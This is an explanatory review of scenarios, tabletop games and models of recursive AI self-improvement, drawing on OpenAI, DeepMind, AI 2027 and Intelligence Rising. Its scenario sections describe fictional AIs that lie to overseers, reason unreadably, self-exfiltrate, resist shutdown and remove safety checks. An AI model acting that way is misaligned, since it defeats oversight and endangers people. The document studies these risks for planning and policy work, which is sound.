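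OpenAI may already be near the lower threshold. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That is equivalent in volume to three assistants for each researcher, but volume doesn't measure how valuable the work is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

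Somebody at OpenAI has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior members to other teams. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the spokesperson listed leaders but did not say whether they still worked as one team. A central team has a clear advantage here, because faster AI research would advance dangerous cyber and biological capabilities together, and specialists who each watch one of them could miss the common cause.

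Since October OpenAI has been working on further limits. Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development* quotes The Information on an internal effort called "pacing 2.0", which would limit AI systems that can continuously improve themselves. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that all developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor their models better. He would base this limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

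Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is guessing among. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to about 2.7 and 2.5 options. Pachocki suspects that new capabilities could appear at 0.68 to 0.70, or about two options, though he does not know which capabilities.

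Other people should be able to check a trigger, and they cannot yet check this one. Outsiders cannot verify scores on private code, and developers who test on different data cannot compare results. Later training can also make a model much more capable without changing its score from the first, text-predicting stage. Pachocki acknowledges these problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measures. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he named neither an initial limit nor a date, although he thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

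Altman backed the idea. At the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed threshold. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play.

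### DeepMind's four pathways

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, starts from AGI and considers what might follow. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 10,000 experts, that means 100,000 years of expert work in a single year.

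They describe four pathways to superintelligence. The most familiar is scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data. Individual models would not need to become cleverer, because billions of fast copies of a human-level system might already amount to superintelligence. The second is a paradigm shift, such as a new design or training method, which is almost impossible to forecast. Third, superintelligence might emerge from a collective of AGI agents that work together as an automated company or trade in a market. The fourth is recursive self-improvement. All four could operate at once and reinforce one another.

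Genewein and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any loop in which AI helps develop better AI, and they think weak versions are already running. They distinguish three forms, each with a parallel in human evolution.

"Genetic" improvement changes the instructions for building AI, as when a model writes a better training algorithm or designs a better chip. This is the form most people have in mind. It might matter more for AI than it did for humans, because humans could never rewrite their own genes so quickly.

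In "memetic" improvement, later AI systems use or train on what earlier ones produced, including proofs, software tools and records of their reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by training on its own games while its underlying design stayed the same.

"Cooperative" improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialised agents need fewer resources for the same work, and the group uses the freed resources to add agents and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt and farm for his food. They doubt that today's groups of agents gain much from dividing labour, since most of the gain seems to come from working in parallel.

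OpenAI's proposed limit would not catch all of these. A group of agents that learned to divide its labour better, or built a large library of tools, could become far more capable without any change in the underlying model's perplexity. A trigger for recursive self-improvement would require testing whole groups of agents, with their tools and accumulated notes, as well as single models.

### What could slow it down

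Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible bottlenecks, each with something that might overcome it.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow AI | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models outgrow the supply of good training material | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
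| Current methods | Neural networks of today's kind cannot reach AGI | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models that learn from human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from direct experience, large collectives |
| Evaluation | Nobody can properly test general ability above human level | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
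| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash lead people to hold AI back | Competition between companies and countries |

The abstraction barrier is the most speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observation and check them against the physical world, it can progress no faster than its experiments allow.

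Evaluation is the bottleneck most likely to matter inside an AI developer. AlphaZero could improve by itself because every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw. General intelligence has no such clear measure, let alone trustworthiness, so an AI system that builds its successor without a reliable test may build a worse one without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) both discuss the four pathways. *Grounded Scaling* adds that the environments in which AI agents train and work matter as well as the algorithms, and argues for deterministic environments.

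### Eighteen times as many researchers

Genewein and colleagues suspect that the growing difficulty of research will be "perhaps only a minor friction", and they base this on a calculation that readers can check.

The study begins with Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Economists estimate that keeping it going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but AI researchers are software, so a company can run more of them as its effective computing power grows. Each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, spending rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each chip. Together these multiply effective computing power by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the study rounds down to 10.

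At tenfold growth a year, reaching 18 times as many AI researchers takes log 18 ÷ log 10 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months, which agrees with the study's figure of a bit more than a year. But the tenfold figure includes growth in spending, and Genewein and colleagues say the extra researchers would come "at the same cost". Without spending growth, the yearly multiple is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which they elsewhere round down to 4.

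| What grows | Yearly multiple | Time to reach 18 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, algorithms and spending | 10 | 15 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 | 23 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, rounded down | 4 | 25 months |
| Algorithms alone | 3 | 32 months |

The paper concedes that leaving out the extra spending would make its numbers "a bit lower", but doing so lengthens the wait by half to two-thirds. This weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, because two years is still very short compared with the decades that chip research took.

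They add that a company could run about 20 times as many AI research agents within hours by moving chips from other work. That is possible only if the agents use no more than 5 per cent of the available chips to begin with. A developer already using a fifth of its computing power for these agents could run at most five times as many.

The larger doubt is that AI research may get harder more quickly than chip research did, since a field that advances faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Genewein and colleagues also accept that their argument covers only the thinking part of research, not the experiments.

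### From a map to a decision

A technical map of this kind can help planners choose what to worry about, but they cannot use it to rehearse decisions, because it includes no chief executive who receives bad news, no minister with a legal power and no deadline. Genewein and colleagues set legal and regulatory constraints aside at the start, which is reasonable in a study of technology. But it has an odd effect on their list of seven factors, which treats deliberate slowdown, like data and electricity, as something that might happen to AI, even though it is the only one that happens because somebody chooses it.

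They advise tracking how far AI has automated AI research, which they call a relatively modest measure that could bring disproportionate benefits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* offers a reason to start before AGI arrives, since in its model progress becomes self-amplifying when the feedback is strong enough, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. However, tracking automation does not by itself establish what level should trigger action.

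A planner could turn part of the map, such as the evaluation bottleneck, into an exercise. Suppose DeepMind's leaders learn on a Monday that a new model, built largely by AI agents, has got top marks on every test they have. They can no longer use the tests to tell whether its successor would be better or worse, and the next training run is due to start on Friday. The safety staff want three months to write new tests, and the agents offer to write them overnight. On Wednesday the facilitators announce that a rival has released a stronger model. The players then have to decide whether Friday's run goes ahead, who may overrule that decision, and what to tell the government of Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters.

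## The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario and tabletop game

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about automated AI research. Unlike Genewein and colleagues' map, it is full of people and deadlines. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor. He worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), he was willing to give up $2 million in shares rather than accept a clause that would have stopped him criticising the company.

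The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. After finishing a bleak ending, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

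Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* by asking at each step what would most probably happen next, rather than by combining a few uncertainties into several possible futures. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a scenario. Readers can check it against events, which they can't do with Anthropic's three undated futures, but they get only one path for most of its length.

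### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its agents are expensive and often bungle their tasks. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, to beat its American competitors and DeepCent, China's leading AI company. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI.

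Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and trains continuously, learning each day from data that the previous day's version produced. It is nearly as good as the best people at designing and running experiments, but its "research taste", or judgement about what to study, only matches that of a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile. Favaro and Clark found the same weakness in Claude. Research now goes three times as fast. Officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, but the President settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. In February Chinese spies steal the model anyway, taking about 4 per cent of it from each of 25 servers in under two hours.

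In March thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in strings of numbers instead of words, which makes it more capable but leaves its supervisors unable to read its reasoning. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets a model spend a lot of computing power on a problem, keeps the best answers, trains a new model to reach them quickly, and repeats the process. The result is Agent-3, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply.

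OpenBrain's safety staff can't determine Agent-3's goals. They catch it lying less often as training goes on, but it may have become either more honest or better at lying. Their tests can't rule out that it is plotting against the company, though most of the few people who know about the model believe it has absorbed its rules properly. According to the narrator, Agent-3 isn't plotting, but it hasn't absorbed the rules properly either, and it does what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good.

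The chain depends most on the next step, training AI in research taste. Code is easy to train on because a program either works or doesn't, while it may take months to see whether a research decision was a good one. OpenBrain uses its new coders to build large numbers of practice research projects, and Agent-3 has become good enough at judging work to mark them. If it were a poor judge, the loop would stall at the evaluation problem that Genewein and colleagues describe, but in the story the training succeeds. According to the summary in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, human researchers contribute nothing by June, and by September AI does all the research and progress is 50 times faster. Agent-4 is then in charge of the work.

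### What a multiplier does to a year

The AI Futures Project calls these speeds AI R&D progress multipliers. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of current AI progress, and leaves out growth in computing power. It accounts for the time experiments take.

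Suppose that ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year.

| Multiplier | When OpenBrain reaches it | Time needed for an ordinary year's progress | Training cost after one year at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Early 2026 | 8 months | 35% of the original |
| 3 | January 2027 | 4 months | 12.5% |
| 4 | March 2027 | 3 months | 6% |
| 50 | September 2027 | About a week | Progress stops first |

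The last row needs a different answer because nobody can halve a cost 50 times. In a similar example, the authors guess that the cost might halve five to ten times before research hits hard limits. At a multiplier of 50, those halvings take five to ten weeks, so the multiplier describes a short burst, not a lasting pace.

Overall AI progress also speeds up by less than the multiplier. If computing power accounts for the other half of progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 times as fast.

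The scenario is more cautious about how much automated coding speeds up research than its reputation suggests. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. This is equivalent to 1.5 million first-rate coders, but research goes only four times as fast because experiments still take time and each additional coder helps less. The scenario's boldest claim is that this speedup rises from 4 times to 50 times in the next six months, doubling about every seven weeks.

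### Two bad endings

In the autumn a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* what is happening, and a government committee that includes AI company leaders has to decide whether to continue. OpenBrain has reason to think that Agent-4 is pursuing goals of its own, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues and humanity loses control of its AI systems. In the "slowdown" ending, it shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer system, which leaves a few executives and politicians with more power than anyone has ever held. The AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040* describes the two outcomes as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

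*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long concerned with the dangers of AI, praises the scenario's emphasis on recursive self-improvement but treats only the race ending as realistic. It describes parts of the slowdown ending as "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo has since accepted the criticism of one of these, that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to switch it off.

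He also has some informal evidence about how a company in OpenBrain's position might behave. Qubit recounts that he asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40 of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and one third. This was only a show of hands, but many of the people who answered might take part in such a decision. A company that gave up the same share of a two-month lead would have about three weeks to find out what was wrong with Agent-4.

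### Playing it out

The project also runs a tabletop game in which players can explore other endings to the scenario, and outside groups now organise their own sessions. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to one such session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, explains the rules. The game opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides whether contested actions succeed, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A session takes three to four hours, which allows at most eight turns, covering eight months to two years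 of events.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with a dozen players and a facilitator from the project. The players acting as a president and his chief of staff sat opposite him, and one man represented everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice for its values, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI system the goals its developers want. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

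Rolling for the AI's values keeps the human players guessing and stops any one person from choosing those values, although the organisers still set the odds. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could. The later turns may therefore be too easy for the humans. The AI's abilities also grow at the pace in *AI 2027*, so the game can test how people respond to that pace but not whether it is realistic.

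Some games change the human characters instead. In one, the US government was far more competent, and more afraid of AI, than the organisers expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was the competent and fearful one, and the AI systems won easily. The United States had more chips and more influence, so China had little to offer it and couldn't even persuade Brazil to back its proposal. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a willing government also needs something to bargain with. In the China game, the American companies' safety tests also mostly looked for flagrant misconduct and missed an AI that wanted power but had scruples about how to get it.

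Kokotajlo writes in a comment on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that months of wild geopolitical upheaval followed by a grand treaty "happen quite often" in the games. This is an organiser's impression rather than a count. Players may seek a treaty partly because the recommended background reading, *AI 2027*, includes a similar deal in its slowdown ending.

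### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wants other people to test their own proposals by writing stories. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges them to write a plausible scenario in which their policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best given what others are doing. In scenario scrutiny, unlike scenario planning, the writer takes one policy and looks for the point at which it fails.

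Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, and events then follow *AI 2027*. The law may well prevent some reckless product releases, but the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect OpenBrain's decision about whether to shut down Agent-4, on which the outcome depends. By September 2027, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company, research is going 50 times faster, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. If OpenBrain's directors keep using Agent-4 and it takes over, no court will be left to award damages. If they shut it down, they hand the lead to DeepCent, which the law is unlikely to reach.

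A supporter of liability can reply that the scenario depicts the wrong danger. If the main danger is criminals misusing a product, the courts will still exist afterwards and the threat of damages should make companies careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this and agrees that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. The argument then moves from the merits of the law to which danger is more likely, which is often the real disagreement. A policy that passes the test isn't necessarily good. The project compares the test to asking builders for blueprints, which helps a client reject bad bids but doesn't oblige the client to accept a bid that includes them.

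The best evidence for the method is that it changed its inventors' own plan. While drafting their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed to do so didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and verification became a higher real-world priority for them.

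One reader objected that the equilibrium test is useless for leaders who act out of pride or on a whim. The post allows for irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it. But few writers would dare to make a televised insult the turning point of a serious policy scenario, even though such things do influence governments.

### Three companies instead of one

*AI 2027* assumed a single dominant company, but by the start of 2026 several real companies were competing for the lead. A later scenario about competing AIs, written mainly by a participant in a research training programme, corrects this by giving OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. It also drops the assumption that Agent-4 accepts its own shutdown.

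Companies release powerful AI sooner because they are competing for the customers and investors they need to pay for their data centres. A NeuroMorph agent updating a hospital network's software removes a safety check to save time, and four patients in intensive care die. The public, already angry about lost jobs, turns against AI. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government is ready to act. It makes Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

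By then Agent-4 has secretly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy escapes from China as well, publishes itself on the internet, and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The crisis ends in a treaty that at first shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The treaty rests on a secret bargain in which the AI systems divide outer space among themselves and leave humanity a quarter.

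In this scenario the race for customers gives society an early warning, whereas in *AI 2027* secrecy keeps most of the world ignorant until it is nearly too late. The AI Futures Project judges that this makes both loss of control and concentrated power less likely. Close rivals also produce a greater variety of models, which raises the chance of a trustworthy one as well as a dangerous one. The pressure to cut corners grows, but this makes little difference in the story because OpenBrain already spent only 3 per cent of its computing power on safety.

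The stronger lesson for planners, from Agent-4's resistance, is that a government's plan would need to cover the weeks after a shutdown order as well as the order itself. In *AI 2027* the hard part is deciding to switch Agent-4 off, but here the correct decision comes too late because copies are already running elsewhere.

It is hard to say how much competition contributed to the better outcome, because the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Its ending closely resembles the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, including a new AI that enforces the treaty. The writer had tried two other endings and found problems with both. He says he took the enforcing AI from the original and can't tell whether the resemblance reflects something about the world or the limits of his imagination.

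### How the forecast has held up

The team has graded the 2025 portion of *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) uses the result to suggest that events are moving about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, Agent-3 appears 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, it would appear after 35 months, in March 2028, and the 50-fold acceleration would follow around the end of that year.

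That is a respectable score for a story that struck many people as wild. Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it also predicted how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. But the authors are grading their own predictions, and so far only the easier ones. The AI Futures Project itself says its predictions up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends and are much better grounded than those for 2027, when the feedback loop takes hold. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether a multiplier can go from 4 to 50 in six months.

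In 2025 the team pushed back its median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The main evidence for the earlier dates was METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, which Kokotajlo now thinks doubles every four months.

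However, part of the change came from Kokotajlo's own judgement. He was impressed by a new Claude model and decided that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person one year rather than three. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his current rate.

Sceptics of the fast takeoff mostly argue that limited computing power would restrict experiments. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently, and that better algorithms account for about half of all AI scaling since 2020. But the researchers who found those algorithms had more chips to experiment with every year, so the record can't show how many they would have found with a fixed supply. Whitfill and Wu could not resolve this question either. A sceptic could accept the fourfold speed-up in March 2027, which already allows for bottlenecks,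 and still doubt that better research taste would make up for the shortage of chips by September.

In AI 2027, it takes a year to go from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that outperforms everyone at everything. The AI Futures Project thinks this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In five years, a government could pass laws and train inspectors, but in ten weeks it would have to rely on the powers it already had.

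### A vivid story and a plan

Most readers will remember the year in the title rather than that range. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project says that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is anchoring on it, since even the authors' best guess may not be very likely. A story also can't show how sure its writers are of each step. The team's answer is to write several scenarios with different starting points, and it has promised prizes for the best alternatives by other people.

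This helps, but the alternatives tend to start from *AI 2027*. The scenario about competing AIs keeps its dates and much of its cast, and the game follows its pace. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reports that US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. A government that planned only for this story might be ready for a single runaway company but unprepared for a slow takeoff that gave it years to act.

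The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses the team's method to recommend a plan rather than make a prediction. In this plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated.

Semafor's *View* complains that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that others might make the plan more compelling. The main difficulty is meeting the project's own equilibrium test, which requires an explanation of why both governments would choose the deal and then keep to it. The humans won easily in the game that most resembled this plan, but the organisers had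 set it up with an American government unlike the one they expect.

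## Academic work: the Intelligence Rising game and a formal model of the race

Organisers of AI games mostly share what they learn as anecdotes, but researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State have published a study of 43 sessions of their role-playing game, Intelligence Rising. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer has instead modelled the decision to start recursive self-improvement in a few lines of arithmetic.

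### How the game works

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 that "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Shahar Avin and others developed the game at CSER from 2018. At first it had almost no rules. Players chose roles such as president or chief executive and tried whatever they liked, and a facilitator decided what happened. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, report that this opened up many scenarios but made it hard to find patterns in them. They preferred acting to discussion because, in earlier research on forecasting conflicts, groups that acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than experts or novices who only imagined themselves in another party's position.

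In 2019 a larger team gave the game a fixed structure. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget, scores for hard, soft and cyber power, and "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and chips together. Teams spend talent on a technology tree, a diagram showing which discoveries must come before others. The later version of the tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in complex environments. The fourth and highest level has two kinds of transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, and the other is a broad set of AI services that can together do the same work.

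*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, lists the ways a game can end. A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI or if it leads by three points in one kind of power for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

### One turn at Alphabet

Each turn covers two years and takes about half an hour to play. The figures in this example are invented, but the moves and cards come from the game.

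Two people are playing Alphabet, with five units of talent. They begin by negotiating, and promise to share their safety research with the American government if it regulates lightly. They then choose two actions, at least one of which must be public. They announce a research centre in Europe to attract talent, and secretly try to break into Tencent's computers. Finally, they put four units of talent into a general language model and one into safety.

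The other teams commit to their moves without seeing Alphabet's, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together. Under the 2019 rules, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent, and on the slides a five or a six is a success. If a single success is enough, Alphabet's four dice give it a 1 − (2/3)^4 chance, or about 80 per cent. It succeeds, gains a unit of talent, and can now develop an automated propaganda tool that would increase its soft power. Such tools also create problems, which reduce global stability unless a team deals with them.

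Meanwhile, the Chinese government has used its secret action to steal Alphabet's research. The facilitator tells only the Chinese team that the theft worked, so Alphabet starts the next turn believing it is ahead.

The extra unit of talent is the closest the game comes to automated AI research, because success in one project makes the next one easier. With five dice instead of four, Alphabet's chance of success rises from 80 to 87 per cent. This is a weak feedback loop, and the extra talent could equally represent good researchers joining a successful company. The published rules have no separate stage at which AI does most of the research, so players rehearse the race towards recursive self-improvement but not the process itself. Adler played the AI in the AI Futures Project's game, but nobody does in Intelligence Rising. When a team deploys transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether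 the system is safe, and the story ends.

### What three facilitators observed

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The groups came from universities, think tanks, insurance companies and, in four cases, AI companies. At least 39 games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

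The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators. They were supposed to complete a form about the main events after each game, but did so for only 17 games. Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run a game, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each then separately listed what policymakers should know, what kept recurring in play, and how running the game had changed their own views. Afterwards, the three grouped their answers on a shared virtual board. Writing alone first should have stopped one person from leading the others, although they had been exchanging lessons from their games for years. Most of the findings are stated as "often" or "in quite a few games" rather than as counts.

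When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Governments usually took part by backing companies from their own country, and in a large minority of games the two states competed directly. The most dangerous moment came when one side was about to finish, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories. These invasions slowed AI development but did not stop it.

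Theft was one of the most common events. Teams stole models and research secrets, often without the victim's knowledge, and players who had put all their resources into research found in the last turn that a rival had a copy. American companies also deceived their government far more than Chinese companies deceived theirs.

Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, but players in only a few games agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. After an agreement, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial AI resources cheated.

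Companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it as they neared the top of the technology tree. In almost every game that got that far, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players already knew and cared about AI risk. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that pausing before anyone reached transformative AI often prevented catastrophe. Both findings can hold if players are willing to pause some way before transformative AI but not when they are about to deploy it. In that case, a real agreement would do better to trigger a pause early.

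### Results that come from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people designed the game, ran it, decided which actions succeeded and wrote the study. Several of the findings also follow fairly directly from their design choices.

| What the facilitators observed | What the design contributes |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act first |
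| American policy lurches | The US team faces an election every two turns |
| Technology changes the world within a decade | The designers set a faster pace than they themselves expected |
| The fate of humanity comes down to luck | Dice decide whether transformative AI is safe |

The designers chose the fast pace partly to show players that AI might surprise them and to keep the politics recognisable throughout the game. They later found it more accurate than they had expected. But even if governments always fall behind in the game, they might not do so if AI develops more slowly in reality.

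Other behaviour is harder to attribute to the rules. Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit together and plan as one without being told to, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. Players' refusal to delay is also informative, because under the rules everyone loses if the system turns out to be unsafe. However, they were close to winning and had no later turns to worry about.

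Teams playing China generally acted more consistently than teams playing the United States and took safety at least as seriously. These observations need particular care because the players came mostly from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators could not tell whether those who played China confidently also played it accurately. The facilitators write that they have grown more accepting of China "winning" the race if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states, a large change of view that rests partly on how Western players imagine the Chinese government. Americans also found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, which weakens the finding that a Republican victory usually disrupted cooperation.

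A better test would change one rule at a time. The facilitators could run half the sessions without American elections, for example, and see whether agreements lasted longer. That would take many more games, and somebody would have to record each one as it happened.

### Conitzer's two buttons

Even a perfect record of a role-play would not establish why a team raced. The players may have thought the danger was small, or they may have thought it was enormous but expected their rivals to go ahead anyway. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) separates these motives with a model in which two parties (companies or countries) each decide once whether to start recursive self-improvement, without knowing the other's choice.

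A party that starts a project gains 1, and the other party gains nothing. Starting also causes expected damage *r* to each party. If *r* is 0.75, each party's expected damage is three-quarters of the starter's benefit. Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so two projects do twice the expected damage of one. If both parties start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one does, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither does, both get 0.

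The table gives the results for one of the parties.

| | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| One shared risk, *r* = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the two parties' risks are added together, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other party does. If *r* is 0.25, both should start and both benefit. If *r* is 0.75, each still does better by starting, but both lose 0.5, when they would have lost nothing if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off, and it arises whenever *r* is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, even a selfish party should not start, because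 starting does it more harm than good.

Many people who worry about recursive self-improvement think the danger is far greater than the benefit. Conitzer shows that a race could still happen if a second project adds no danger. This would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With *r* at 1.5, a party that expects the other to start loses 0.5 if it joins in and 1.5 if it holds back, so it joins in. If it expects the other to hold back, it does better to hold back too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, a game in which everybody does best if all cooperate, but cooperating makes sense only for a party that can count on the others.

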